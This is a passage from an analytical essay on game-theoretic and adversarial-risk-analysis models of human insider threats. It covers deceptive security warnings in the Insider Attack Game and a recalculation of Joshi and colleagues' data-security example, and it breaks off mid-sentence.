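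The refusal rate also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the payoffs, which a ranking does not show. If a fully successful attack were worth 48 to the user instead of 24, he would rank the outcomes the same way, but the global detector would have to refuse 75% of requests.

Kantzavelou evaluated the detectors on recorded network data that mixed normal traffic with traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under remote control. The results affect the players' payoffs. Such data can show how well software recognises hostile traffic, but not whether an employee would attack a third of the time or how he would react to having a quarter of his honest requests refused.

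### Paying people to play the insider

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues devised the Insider Attack Game to study how people choose (*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, 2021). They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and analysed the choices of 290 of them. Each participant played an employee stealing data from their company. Participants earned $1 for finishing and 2 cents per point, up to another $4.50.

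On each turn the player saw six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching them. He knew the reward for robbing each computer, the penalty if an analyst was there, and how often an analyst watched it. He picked one. In some versions, he might then see a warning that an analyst was monitoring it. He then chose whether to go ahead or withdraw for zero points. He played five practice turns and then four rounds of 25 turns.

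Some of the warnings were bluffs, following a scheme that Haifeng Xu and colleagues designed in 2015 for perfectly rational attackers. The player always gets a warning if an analyst is watching. If nobody is watching, he gets one with probability

*mL* / ((1 − *m*)*G*),

where *m* is how often an analyst watches that computer, *L* is the penalty and *G* is the reward. One of the computers in the first round had a reward and a penalty of 5 and an analyst 36% of the time. For that computer the formula gives about 0.56, so the player sees a true warning on 36% of his visits and a false one on another 36%. After a warning he is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5, and attacking is worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing.

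If he withdraws at every warning, he steals data only on the remaining 28% of visits, when he knows nobody is watching. Without warnings he would attack every time and succeed on 64% of visits. His average score is 1.4 points either way, because with warnings he steals less often but also avoids penalties. The warnings would therefore be worthless to the defender in a zero-sum game, but they help a defender who cares more about losing data than about catching thieves.

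The scheme has a weak point, which is that it makes the attacker indifferent and then counts on him to withdraw. The logit form predicts that an indifferent player attacks half the time, whatever his precision. The players did so even more often:

| Version of the game | Players | Attack rate if perfectly rational | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings, some false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
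| Same, with the share of false warnings shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Players who saw a warning attacked anyway almost three quarters of the time. Telling them how often the warnings for that computer were false made no detectable difference. The bluffs still prevented some attacks, since players attacked unwatched computers about 80% of the time instead of nearly always. Cranford and colleagues ran the three versions at different times instead of randomly assigning volunteers to them, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison, though they seem unlikely to explain a gap between 33% and 79%.

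Random mistakes cannot explain the gap either, because the logit form predicts an attack rate of no more than 50% when the average payoff from attacking is zero. Cranford and colleagues explain the rest of the gap with a computer model of memory. The model stores past turns and estimates the result of an attack by averaging over them, with more weight on recent or similar turns. It also stores the result it expected on each turn, so after an unexpected loss, the stored expectation of a win reduces the effect of the loss on later estimates. An earlier version stored only actual results and attacked after about half of the warnings. The version that stores expectations matches the players much more closely, but this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the researchers had revised the model to represent human behaviour better.

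The tendency to attack may have a simpler explanation than a quirk of memory. The instructions told volunteers that their goal was to steal data, and withdrawing meant sitting out the game they had signed up to play.

Players also varied widely around the average. Almost half of them attacked on more than 95% of turns, while others mostly obeyed the warnings. A quantal response model with a single precision would describe a moderately careless insider who may resemble few of the players. A defender could use better warnings to influence the players who mostly obeyed, but perhaps not those who almost always attacked.

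### Warning less often

In *Warning Time*, Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019) proposed giving fewer warnings while keeping the same share of them false. For the computer in the example, cutting warnings by a quarter would mean a true warning on 27% of visits and a false one on another 27%. The absence of a warning would no longer prove that the computer was unwatched, because an analyst would be watching on about a fifth of the visits without one. A perfectly rational insider would still obey every warning, but would succeed on 37% of visits instead of 28%. The scheme therefore makes sense only if people take rarer warnings more seriously.

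In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues compared six schemes in the same game: no warnings, Xu's scheme, a uniform cut of a quarter in the frequency of warnings, two schemes that set a different frequency for each computer, and one that adjusted only the share of false warnings. To design the two tailored schemes, they trained a decision tree and a neural network on 17,786 earlier occasions when a player had seen a warning.

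Over the whole game, the two tailored schemes protected the computers best, and the uniform cut also did better than Xu's scheme. The tailored schemes warned almost as often as Xu's on unattractive computers, but closer to half as often on risky ones with large rewards. The scheme that changed only the share of false warnings warned too often and did worse than Xu's, which supports the view that players had become numb to warnings and were not just reacting to bluffs.

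But a defender can cut back on warnings only so far. Players who saw no warning attacked more than 96% of the time under every scheme, so the new possibility of a silent analyst barely deterred them, and each omitted warning almost always led to an attack. For this reason, the uniform cut did worse than Xu's scheme in the last round, even though players obeyed its warnings more. The neural-network scheme did better by warning sparingly in the early rounds and more often in the last, after players had learned to take warnings seriously.

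These results do not require very good predictions of individuals. The neural network was right about 78% of the time in the first round, but its reported accuracy, precision and recall show that it predicted an attack almost every time. It helped by estimating how the attack rate changes with the frequency of warnings. Since Cooney and colleagues trained and tested the schemes on people from the same website playing the same game, the best warning frequencies they found may not be best for other people.

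*Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) used the memory model to adjust the warnings to each player during the game. Players obeyed the warnings more often, but still attacked more than the model predicted. Some said afterwards that they had ignored the warnings altogether, so the group's later simulations assumed that 23% of players do.

The memory model erred in the other direction when the warnings became unreliable. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) imitated an attacker missing or imagining warnings by leaving out 30% of the scheduled warnings and adding one on 10% of the occasions when none was due. The 101 players whose results they analysed attacked less often than the model had predicted, and less often than the players in the 2021 experiment. Many attacked on about 60% of turns,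 and far fewer attacked almost every time.

The instructions had promised that a computer without a warning was always safe, which was no longer true. Players who lost points on a "safe" computer kept attacking computers without warnings, but became more cautious when they did see a warning. Cranford and colleagues suggest that players remembered the unexpected loss as if a warning had been there. The model fitted the results well when the researchers changed it to work this way, but they made the change after seeing the results. Another weakness of the comparison with 2021 is that the new players earned 1 cent a point instead of 2, so they had half as much to gain from an attack.

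### From volunteers to employees

The volunteers differ from real insiders in ways that affect the results. A player in the Insider Attack Game could try a hundred thefts in one sitting and learn each result immediately. He learned about the warnings mostly by ignoring them and getting away with it. An employee may attempt a single theft and not find out for years whether anyone noticed. Being caught cost the player at most 20 cents, whereas Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Cranford and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers lack the expertise and motivation of professional attackers, who might cope better with unreliable warnings.

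The volunteers also did not decide to become insiders. They were given that role and asked to attack, so their attack rate of 79% does not indicate how many employees would steal, and the experiment cannot show whether a warning would stop an honest person from starting.

Recruiting employees solves only part of this problem. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gave its own staff monitored laptops and a scenario that varied their reasons for searching the internal network and the internet, to test whether people with malicious intent search differently from people with benign intent. The participants knew the organisation and its systems, as an insider would, but their malice was still part of the scenario. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either. Azaria and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Analysis of Insider Threat*, used 795 people from Mechanical Turk to generate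 data for detection software, because known malicious insiders are too rare to provide enough.

Experiments with volunteers are more useful for finding out whether a defence depends on an unrealistic assumption about people. Xu's scheme depends on attackers withdrawing whenever they are indifferent, and most of the volunteers did not, even in a simple game that showed them the exact odds. Employees, who have to guess the odds, are unlikely to withdraw reliably. An administrator therefore has good reason to make the expected result of ignoring a warning clearly bad for the attacker instead of exactly neutral, by bluffing less or watching more. The experiments cannot show how bad it has to be.

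The same problem arises if an analyst uses a precision estimated from a laboratory experiment. In the version without warnings, attacking was worth about 1.4 points more than withdrawing, and players attacked 98.4% of the time. In the logit form, this implies a precision of about 3 per point, or nearly 150 per dollar. An employee with that precision would choose an option worth 10 cents less than the best one about once in two million decisions.

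## Defend, attack, defend: solving the problem from the organisation's side

Unlike the organisation in the audit game, most companies already restrict access, keep logs and train their staff, and an employee thinking of stealing knows roughly what defences he faces. If the company notices a theft, it has to decide what to do. Joshi and colleagues argue for a defend-attack-defend model of insider threats, in which the organisation installs defences, the insider sees them and acts, and the organisation responds.

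The insider sees the administrator's first choice before he acts, so she gains nothing by choosing it at random, unlike in the audit game, where being unpredictable helped her. Instead, she has to predict how he will react to each defence she might install. Secret audits still fit the model if the insider knows that an audit programme exists and how often it checks people, but not the dates.

### Defending a power grid

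The sequence comes from research on protecting infrastructure against terrorists. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, wrote it as a single nested problem:

min over *w* [ max over *x* [ min over *y* of *cy* ] ].

Here *w* is the defender's plan for which assets to protect, *x* is the attacker's plan for which to destroy, *y* is how the defender runs what is left, and *cy* is the cost of running it, including penalties for unserved customers. The analyst solves the problem from the inside out. For each combination of defences and attack, she finds the cheapest way to run the damaged system. For each set of defences, she then finds the attack that maximises this cost. Finally, she picks the defences that make this maximum cost as low as possible.

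Brown and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical electricity grid with 69 power lines, of which the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. The nested calculation produced a plan that protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack and reduced the cost to $421,028 an hour. A planner's natural reaction would be to protect all four and then use the other four protections as well as possible. The attacker would then cut other lines, at a cost of $538,192 an hour. That is almost 28% more than under the nested plan, because the planner would be defending against an attack that the attacker would no longer choose.

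The model assumes that the attacker knows the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues call this prudent, since an attacker who knows less can do no more damage. They also want civilian planners to prepare for what is possible instead of what someone judges to be likely. Planning for the worst case gives the same kind of guarantee as a zero-sum game, which is reasonable to want against terrorists but suits insiders less well. An employee who steals for money is not trying to do his employer as much damage as possible, and most employees never attack at all.

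The final step of the model also needs changing. The defender of a grid responds to an attack by rerouting electricity, but after a leak an organisation may have to look for the culprit among its own staff, and its best response depends on whether it succeeds.

Another example from Brown and colleagues shows how much a defender can lose by letting the attacker see her defences. They calculated that around Yuma, Arizona, near the Mexican border, visible checkpoints, sensors and patrols would raise the chance of detecting an infiltrator from 0.04 to 0.11, while one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks would raise it to 0.6. They concede that infiltrators would eventually catch on. An employee who works alongside the people running the sensors would probably catch on sooner.

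### Forecasting the insider instead of assuming the worst

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a framework that combines game theory with statistical risk analysis. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) solves the problem for one player only, usually the defender, rather than looking for an equilibrium. She doesn't know the attacker's goals and beliefs, so she describes them with probabilities, works out what he would do in each case, and chooses her best action against the resulting forecast.

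In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Some of it concerns chance, such as whether copying a file will set off an alarm. Some concerns unknown facts about the attacker, such as how much he wants the money. The rest concerns how he makes decisions. He might calculate an equilibrium, respond to a guess about the defender, or follow a habit. She can combine these possibilities, for example by giving each a probability of one third.

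A variant of the audit game, again with invented numbers, shows how such a forecast changes the advice. The administrator decides whether to install monitoring. The insider sees her decision and then steals or waits. If the insider steals, the organisation immediately loses 5. The administrator identifies the thief half the time with monitoring and a quarter of the time without it.

She then responds. If she does nothing, later thefts will cost another 6. If she has identified the thief, she can dismiss him at a cost of 1, which prevents those thefts. If she hasn't, her best option is to tighten controls for everyone, which costs 2 and halves the later losses to 3. A theft therefore costs 6 in total if she identifies the thief and 10 if she doesn't. The average cost of a theft is 8 with monitoring and 9 without.

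The insider gains 5 if she fails to identify him and suffers a penalty of *L* if she succeeds. With monitoring, stealing is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5*L* to him, so he steals if *L* is below 5. Without monitoring it is worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25*L*, so he steals if *L* is below 15. The value of monitoring to the administrator depends on how she predicts his choice:

| Her prediction | Loss without monitoring | Loss with monitoring | Most she should pay for monitoring |
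|---|---|---|---|
| He does whatever costs her most | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| His penalty *L* is exactly 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| *L* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 | 6.75 | 2 | 4.75 |

The first row shows Brown and colleagues' nested problem. The insider steals no matter what the defender does, so monitoring only helps her identify him. The second row shows a game in which she knows his payoffs, and monitoring deters him completely. The third shows the ARA forecast. A quarter of the insiders she can imagine would steal even with monitoring and a quarter would never steal, so monitoring changes the behaviour of only half of them.

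If monitoring costs 3, an administrator who plans for the worst will not buy it, but one who uses the forecast will. If it costs 6, an administrator who uses the forecast will not buy it, but one who relies on a single best guess of 10 for the penalty will, even though 10 is also the forecast's average. Planning for an average insider makes her too confident that monitoring will change what the insider does.

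The forecast doesn't limit her losses, however. If she pays 3 for monitoring and the insider steals anyway, she loses 11 on average, compared with 9 if she had not bought it. Relying on the forecast instead of planning for the worst case exposes her to this larger loss, and is worthwhile only if her range of penalties has some basis.

### How the forecast handles an attacker who thinks about the defender

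In the monitoring example, the insider only had to look at what the administrator had installed. His behaviour is harder to forecast when he must also predict something she hasn't done yet. According to Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, the 2009 paper mainly applied ARA to auctions, where each bidder has this problem. Their paper extends ARA to security, including the defend-attack-defend sequence.

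In one example, the government decides whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the government's choice. The government believes there is an 80% chance that it faces a sophisticated group, which tries to predict its choice by working through the government's decision problem. To forecast this group's behaviour, an analyst has to estimate what the terrorists think the government wants and what they think the government expects them to do.

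This reasoning could go on forever, so Rios and Rios Insua stop when the analyst has no more information to offer. At that level they treat every probability as equally likely, and they recommend testing whether the advice changes when this assumption does. For the less sophisticated group, they skip the reasoning and assume that the terrorists think marshals are likely.

They then used Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing the unknown quantities at random many times and counting the results. In 10,000 draws, the sophisticated group attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the other group 39%. Weighted by the probability of each group, this gives a 75% chance of an attempt. Using marshals then had an expected utility of 74.0, compared with 45.9 for not using them. (A utility is a payoff that also reflects the player's attitude to risk.)

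These forecast percentages reflect only the defender's uncertainty about which attacker she faces. Each imagined attacker always picks his best option, so the percentages are neither mixed strategies nor error rates like those in a quantal response model.

Rios and Rios Insua criticise an earlier proposal by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which made the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. They argue that an ideal attacker would certainly choose the best attack. The volunteers in the Insider Attack Game were not ideal attackers, so this objection is weaker for real insiders than for theoretical ones. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial risk analysis (ARA) had no general method for imperfectly rational attackers when they wrote.

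### The insider model step by step

Joshi and colleagues applied ARA to insider threats in a 2019 preprint, and a journal version followed as Joshi, Rios Aliaga and Rios Insua (2020). The preprint's first model has five steps:

1. The organisation chooses a set of preventive measures, *d*₁.
2. The insider sees these measures and chooses an attack, *a*, which may be no attack.
3. The attack has an outcome, *s*, such as success or failure.
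4. The organisation either identifies the culprit or doesn't. This result is *e*.
5. Knowing *s* and *e*, the organisation chooses a response, *d*₂, to end the attack, limit the damage and perhaps prevent the next one.

The administrator solves her problem backwards, starting with the response. Let *u*(*d*₁, *s*, *e*, *d*₂) be her utility for each way the game can end. For each combination of defences, outcome and identification, she finds the best response and records its value:

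*V*(*d*₁, *s*, *e*) = max over *d*₂ of *u*(*d*₁, *s*, *e*, *d*₂).

She does not yet know how an attack would turn out or whether she would identify the culprit, so she averages over both:

*W*(*d*₁, *a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *d*₁, *a*) Σₑ *P*(*e* | *d*₁, *a*, *s*) *V*(*d*₁, *s*, *e*).

In the monitoring example, which had only one possible outcome for a theft, *V* is a loss of 6 or 10, and *W* for a theft is a loss of 8 or 9, before the price of monitoring. The last average is over the insider's possible attacks:

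*EU*(*d*₁) = Σₐ *P*(*a* | *d*₁) *W*(*d*₁, *a*).

She installs the defences with the highest *EU*. If an attack follows, she looks up the best response to what she then observes.

Identification affects both her best response and her forecast of the attack. Her response changes because dismissing a thief does little good if she has identified the wrong person or no one. Her forecast changes because the insider's utility depends on whether she identifies him and how she responds. An insider who hopes to leak again can therefore prefer a small attack that leaves the controls unchanged to a large one that leads to a major upgrade. Neither the audit game nor its repeated version could represent this choice.

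The model still treats identification fairly simply, as a yes or no result. The organisation can fail to find the culprit, but the model doesn't allow for accusing an innocent colleague, as Trenchant appears to have done. In the model, the organisation also always learns the outcome of the attack before it responds, whereas Williams sold code for more than two years before his employer learned that a broker had some of it. An analyst could add a third result for a false accusation and another event for discovering the leak, but each would need more probabilities.

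The administrator's utility depends on the outcome of an attack but not on the attack itself. If the only outcomes are "success" and "failure", a successful small theft lowers her utility as much as a successful large one. An analyst can avoid this by defining outcomes according to the damage done.

### Turning uncertain goals into a forecast of attacks

The remaining quantity is *P*(*a* | *d*₁), the probability of each attack given the defences. The administrator can estimate it directly from experience, but Joshi and colleagues prefer to derive it from the insider's decision problem. In their data-security example, the two methods lead to different recommended defences.

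To derive it, she imagines the game from his side. He has a utility *U*(*a*, *s*, *e*, *d*₂) and beliefs *Q* about whether an attack would succeed, whether she would identify him and how she would respond. She knows none of these, so she gives each one a probability distribution. For example, she may think he probably puts his chance of being identified at around 60%, but could put it anywhere from 30% to 90%.

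The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw one utility function and one set of beliefs at random from her distributions. Together they describe one possible insider.
2. For each defence and each attack, calculate this insider's expected utility: Σₛ *Q*(*s* | *d*₁, *a*) Σₑ *Q*(*e* | *d*₁, *a*, *s*) Σ *Q*(*d*₂ | *d*₁, *a*, *s*, *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*, *e*, *d*₂), where the last sum covers her possible responses.
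3. For each defence, record the attack that gives him the highest expected utility.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which he prefers attack *a* against defence *d*₁ is the estimate of *P*(*a* | *d*₁).

Joshi and colleagues used 1,000 draws, which is enough to keep the random error in each estimated probability to about three percentage points. More draws would reduce this error but would not correct a mistaken view of what insiders want.

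The insider's beliefs do not have to be true. The administrator may know that her detection software catches most thieves while thinking that the insider expects to evade it. The model can therefore include an overconfident insider, who chooses sensibly given his beliefs but still makes a bad decision. In a standard complete-information game, both sides would use the same odds or at least know each other's.

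The attacker's utility depends on the attack, its outcome, whether he is identified and the defender's response, but not on the defences she has already put in place. Those defences can therefore change his chances but not his motives, so the formulas cannot represent an employee who starts leaking because he resents the new monitoring software. To include him, the analyst would have to let *U* depend on *d*₁, which changes the mathematics only slightly but requires another set of judgements about him.

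### What the defender has to supply

Elicitation means turning a person's judgement into the probabilities and utilities a model needs. The table shows how much elicitation the first model requires for a problem the size of Joshi and colleagues' example, which has three defences, three attacks, two outcomes and three responses.

| Quantity | What the administrator supplies | How many |
|---|---|---|
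| *u*(*d*₁, *s*, *e*, *d*₂) | Her utility for each way the game can end | 36 numbers |
| *P*(*s* \| *d*₁, *a*) | Her probability that an attack succeeds | 9 numbers |
| *P*(*e* \| *d*₁, *a*, *s*) | Her probability of identifying the culprit | 18 numbers |
| *U*(*a*, *s*, *e*, *d*₂) | Her uncertainty about the insider's utility | 36 distributions |
| *Q*(*s* \| *d*₁, *a*) | Her uncertainty about his view of his chances of success | 9 distributions |
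| *Q*(*e* \| *d*₁, *a*, *s*) | Her uncertainty about his view of the risk of identification | 18 distributions |
| *Q*(*d*₂ \| *d*₁, *a*, *s*, *e*) | Her uncertainty about how he expects her to respond | 36 distributions |

This comes to 63 numbers and 99 distributions for a small problem. If she assumes she can value the defences, the result of the attack and the response separately and add up the values, as Joshi and colleagues do, she needs ten utilities instead of 36. She could also replace all 99 distributions with nine numbers by estimating the attack probabilities directly, but those nine estimates would have to reflect everything she thinks about the insider.

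The first three rows are ordinary risk analysis. An organisation can ask its security staff how often a tool catches a test theft, and its managers what a leak would cost. The last row is the hardest to fill in because it concerns what the insider expects the administrator to do, and she has not yet decided. As in the hijacking example, she may need to imagine how the insider analyses her problem. Joshi and colleagues refer readers to Rios and Rios Insua's methods for this.

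Joshi and colleagues describe their models as practical to solve, and computationally they are, because they require only averages and comparisons over short lists of options. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, could not yet solve their nested problem for a full-scale grid. But the simpler computation leaves more work for the person supplying the judgements. Banks and colleagues, who favour ARA, say that every version of it takes significant effort. An organisation with little evidence about insiders may find it harder to justify its inputs than to run the simulation.

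### Colleagues and culture

The first model includes only the administrator and the insider, although a colleague is often in the best position to notice that something is wrong. Joshi and colleagues' second model adds two events between the organisation's first defences and the attack. First, the organisation's culture turns out to be either good or "not so good", with probabilities that depend on the defences. Then the insider's colleagues may block the attack, which ends the game. If they don't, the game continues as before, with an attack, an outcome, possible identification of the insider, and a response by the organisation.

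They define a good culture as one in which most employees do their jobs properly and follow the procedures for preventing attacks, so someone will report suspicious activity. In a poor one, some employees ignore the procedures or are afraid to report what they see. The culture depends on the defences because staff may resent intrusive measures.

The administrator must also supply the probability of a good culture under each set of defences, the probability that colleagues block an attack in each culture, and the value to her of a blocked attack. She can estimate the first partly from staff surveys, so it is one of the few quantities in the model that an organisation could measure. Her forecasts of the attack and its outcome now apply only when colleagues have not blocked it.

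Although the second model looks more complicated, culture affects the result only through the chance of blocking an attack. For each set of defences, this chance is

*B*(*d*₁) = *P*(good | *d*₁) *P*(block | *d*₁, good) + *P*(poor | *d*₁) *P*(block | *d*₁, poor),

and the expected utility is

*EU*(*d*₁) = *B*(*d*₁) × (utility if blocked) + (1 − *B*(*d*₁)) × (expected utility if not blocked).

Suppose that in the monitoring example colleagues block 70% of attacks in a good culture and 20% in a poor one. Monitoring lowers the chance of a good culture from 80% to 40%, so the share of attacks that colleagues block falls from 60% to 40%. If a blocked attack causes no loss, the expected loss is 0.4 × 6.75 = 2.7 without monitoring and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 with it. The most she should pay for monitoring falls from 4.75 to 1.5.

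With these numbers, most of this fall occurs because colleagues already block many of the attacks that monitoring would stop. If monitoring left the culture unchanged, colleagues would still block 60% of attacks, and monitoring would be worth 0.4 × 4.75, or 1.9. The rest of the fall, which is smaller, comes from damage to the culture.

The model gives culture less influence than Joshi and colleagues describe. They write that mistrust could motivate an employee to turn against the organisation, but in their formulas the attack forecast does not depend on the culture. They place the blocking event before the insider chooses his attack, so vigilant colleagues can stop him but not deter him. The game also ends when colleagues block an attack, even if nobody has identified the insider. If he is still employed, he could try again, which is the problem the identification step was meant to capture.

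In an earlier draft, from February 2019, Joshi and colleagues instead divided employees into three groups, which they called the good, the bad and the ugly. Good employees follow procedures and report suspicions. Bad ones misuse or ignore procedures, by accident or on purpose, but don't intend to cause harm. Ugly ones attack the organisation. The draft included several versions of the game, in which the groups acted one after another or at the same time. It modelled only the attackers as strategic and treated the other two groups as chance events, which an organisation could estimate from past behaviour.

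The later preprint drops this scheme because the mix of employees differs between organisations and between attacks, so no single division would fit them all. Replacing the three groups with one culture makes the model easier to use, but it removes the draft's separate payoff term for what careless employees did. In the later formulas, carelessness matters only because it makes a deliberate attack harder to block, so there is no separate term for an employee who leaks data by accident. The draft had no identification step, and its example assumed that every attack would eventually be discovered.

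If the administrator isn't sure whether colleagues will affect the insider, she can use both models. Joshi et al. suggest giving each model a probability and averaging each defence's expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The utilities must be on the same scale, so she has to define zero the same way in both models.

### How new the model was

Joshi and colleagues say their paper is the first to model an organisation's initial defences against insiders and to treat the problem as a defence-attack-defence game. The claim is narrow, because Brown and colleagues had used the same sequence 13 years earlier, and Rios and Rios Insua had solved it with adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (Sevillano and colleagues, 2012) had combined the two to advise a ship owner on protecting a vessel, with the pirates moving second.

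In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) had also applied the method to computer security in general. They divided an organisation's controls into those it installs before an attack and those it uses afterwards. Their case study, of a document-management company with 60 staff, covers only the first defence and the attack. Joshi and colleagues added the insider, which raised the questions of who carried out the attack and what the insider's coworkers were doing.

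Their models cover a single attack. When they wrote, there was no general ARA method for games over many periods, so the administrator has to include any later leaks in her utility as one estimate, such as the 6 for later thefts in the monitoring example. With a stochastic game, she could calculate this number from the players' future choices, but she would need much stronger assumptions about what the insider wants.

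Joshi and colleagues also proposed extending ARA to games with three players, such as an organisation, an insider and an outside attacker. Chen, Chen and Hong (2022) later modelled this situation without ARA in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, solving a three-player game for its Nash equilibria. They found that the defender should defend more actively against inadvertent insiders than against malicious ones, even though malicious insiders cause greater losses. Joshi and colleagues' formulas do not allow that comparison, because the only insider who chooses an attack in them is malicious.

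## A worked data-security case and what it depends on

Joshi and colleagues illustrate their models with an organisation that collects data, already limits access to authorised staff and is considering one more layer of defence. The administrator can buy anomaly detection (software that flags unusual activity and tracks where data has been), invest in security measures and staff training, or carry out random audits. The insider's attack can be small, medium or large, and it either succeeds or fails. The administrator then makes a major upgrade to her defences, a minor upgrade or none.

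Joshi and colleagues chose the numbers to show how the method works, and they print all of them, so a reader can redo the calculations. Doing so reveals two problems: the insider usually prefers to fail, and part of the arithmetic is wrong. The recalculations below use the inputs in the 2019 preprint. Joshi and colleagues may have corrected the figures in the journal version, so anyone relying on them should check that version first.

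### From the inputs to one number

In one case, the administrator uses anomaly detection and the insider attempts a small attack. Anomaly detection is the most expensive defence, so it scores −100 on the preprint's scale, compared with −60 for training and −50 for audits. A minor upgrade afterwards is worth 25, a major one 0, and no upgrade −100, so the administrator makes a minor upgrade whatever has happened. A failed attack is worth 100 to her if she identifies the insider and 0 if she doesn't. A successful attack is worth 50 if she identifies the insider and −100 if she doesn't.

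She gives a small attack a 10% chance of success against anomaly detection. She expects to identify the insider 60% of the time after a success and 70% of the time after a failure. The calculation is then:

- after a success: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−100) = −10
- after a failure: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- on average: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 70 = 62

Adding the −100 for the software and the 25 for the minor upgrade gives −13. The same steps give the other eight values:

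| First defence | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 |
| Training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 |

The organisation does better against larger attacks, whichever defence it picks. It expects them to fail more often and, except under audits, to be easier to trace, and its utility does not depend on how much the insider takes. The example also leaves out the option of not attacking, which the general model allows, so a defence can change the size of the attack but cannot deter it.

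### Two forecasts of the same insider

Joshi and colleagues forecast the size of the attack twice, first from the administrator's intuition and then by simulating the insider's decision.

| First defence | Forecast | Small | Medium | Large | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Intuition | 80% | 15% | 5% | −9.9 |
| Anomaly detection | Simulation | 6.7% | 9.0% | 84.3% | 8.8 |
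| Training | Intuition | 20% | 60% | 20% | −7.6 |
| Training | Simulation | 49.9% | 18.9% | 31.2% | −10.65 |
| Random audits | Intuition | 50% | 40% | 10% | −56.8 |
| Random audits | Simulation | 19.6% | 10.5% | 69.9% | −48.2 |

Intuition narrowly favours training. The simulation favours anomaly detection by more than 19 points.

The earlier table shows why. Anomaly detection does better than training against an attack of any given size, so training can win only if anomaly detection leads the insider to make smaller attacks. Under the intuitive forecast, it does, as if monitoring made insiders cautious. Even then, training wins only narrowly, and anomaly detection would come out ahead if the administrator moved ten percentage points from small to large attacks in her forecast for it.

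The simulation predicts that the insider will launch a large attack 84% of the time when he faces the defence most likely to stop and identify him, although one would expect a thief to do something less conspicuous.

### An insider who would rather fail

Joshi and colleagues write that the insider is better off if he succeeds and escapes detection, but their numbers imply that he is usually better off failing.

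The insider's utility depends mostly on what the organisation does next. It is close to 100 if the organisation does not upgrade, between −20 and −65 on average after a minor upgrade, and −80 or lower after a major one. A successful attack adds nothing to his utility if the organisation does not upgrade, and often only about 10 points if it does. But he believes the organisation probably won't upgrade after a failed attack and is much more likely to do so after a successful one.

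For a small attack under anomaly detection, when the administrator identifies him, his average utility is

- after a failure: 0.01 × (−95) + 0.09 × (−65) + 0.90 × 97 ≈ 81
- after a success: 0.10 × (−85) + 0.30 × (−55) + 0.60 × 97 ≈ 33

The terms are for a major upgrade, a minor upgrade and no upgrade. (The 97 comes from an exponential distribution written as Exp(3), taking the 3 as its mean. If the 3 is a rate instead, the two results are about 83 and 35.)

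Throughout the example, for every defence and attack size and whether or not she identifies him, he is on average at least 47 points better off after a failure.

Under anomaly detection, this insider prefers a large attack because he gives it only a 5% chance of success. Its expected value to him is about 74, compared with 56 for a small attack and 53 for a medium one. Under training, he gives even a large attack a 70% chance of success, which he would dislike. All three attacks then have negative expected values, and the small one is the least bad at about −9. The simulation recommends anomaly detection because it predicts that the insider will respond with large attacks that he expects to fail.

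Being identified also matters little to the insider in the model. If the organisation's response is the same, it changes his average utility by no more than 10 points, whereas a real employee might lose his job or go to prison. After a failed attack, the insider prefers to be identified, because he thinks an upgrade is then less likely.

The insider is also wrong about how the organisation will respond, since the administrator always makes a minor upgrade. ARA allows for such false beliefs, and Joshi and colleagues say they simplified the value of the upgrades. But this false belief has a large effect on the advice. If an insider with the average utilities and otherwise average beliefs knew that a minor upgrade would follow whatever he did, he would choose a small attack if the administrator chose anomaly detection and a large one if she chose training. She should then choose training, which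 would be worth 8 to her, compared with −13 for anomaly detection.

The recommendation sometimes holds even when the insider has more sensible goals. If he cared only about succeeding, he would launch a small attack whatever the defence, because he thinks small attacks are the most likely to succeed. Anomaly detection would still beat training, scoring −13 against −23.5. The first model's advice may therefore be reasonable, but the simulation is weak evidence for it.

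### The culture model recalculated

For the second model, the administrator also needs the chance that colleagues block the attack. The preprint supposes that a good culture is most likely under training, because employees dislike surveillance and random checks:

| First defence | Chance of a good culture | Blocked in a good culture | Blocked in a poor culture | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
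| Anomaly detection | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Training | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Random audits | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |

A blocked attack is worth 100 to the administrator, minus the cost of the first defence. For training that comes to 40. If colleagues don't block the attack, she subtracts 50 from the expected utility in the first model. With the simulated forecast, training is then worth −10.65 − 50 = −60.65 when the attack goes ahead, and its overall value is

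0.59 × 40 + 0.41 × (−60.65) ≈ −1.3.

The preprint gives 14.4, because it uses −22.54 instead of −60.65. Its figures for the other two defences are wrong in the same place:

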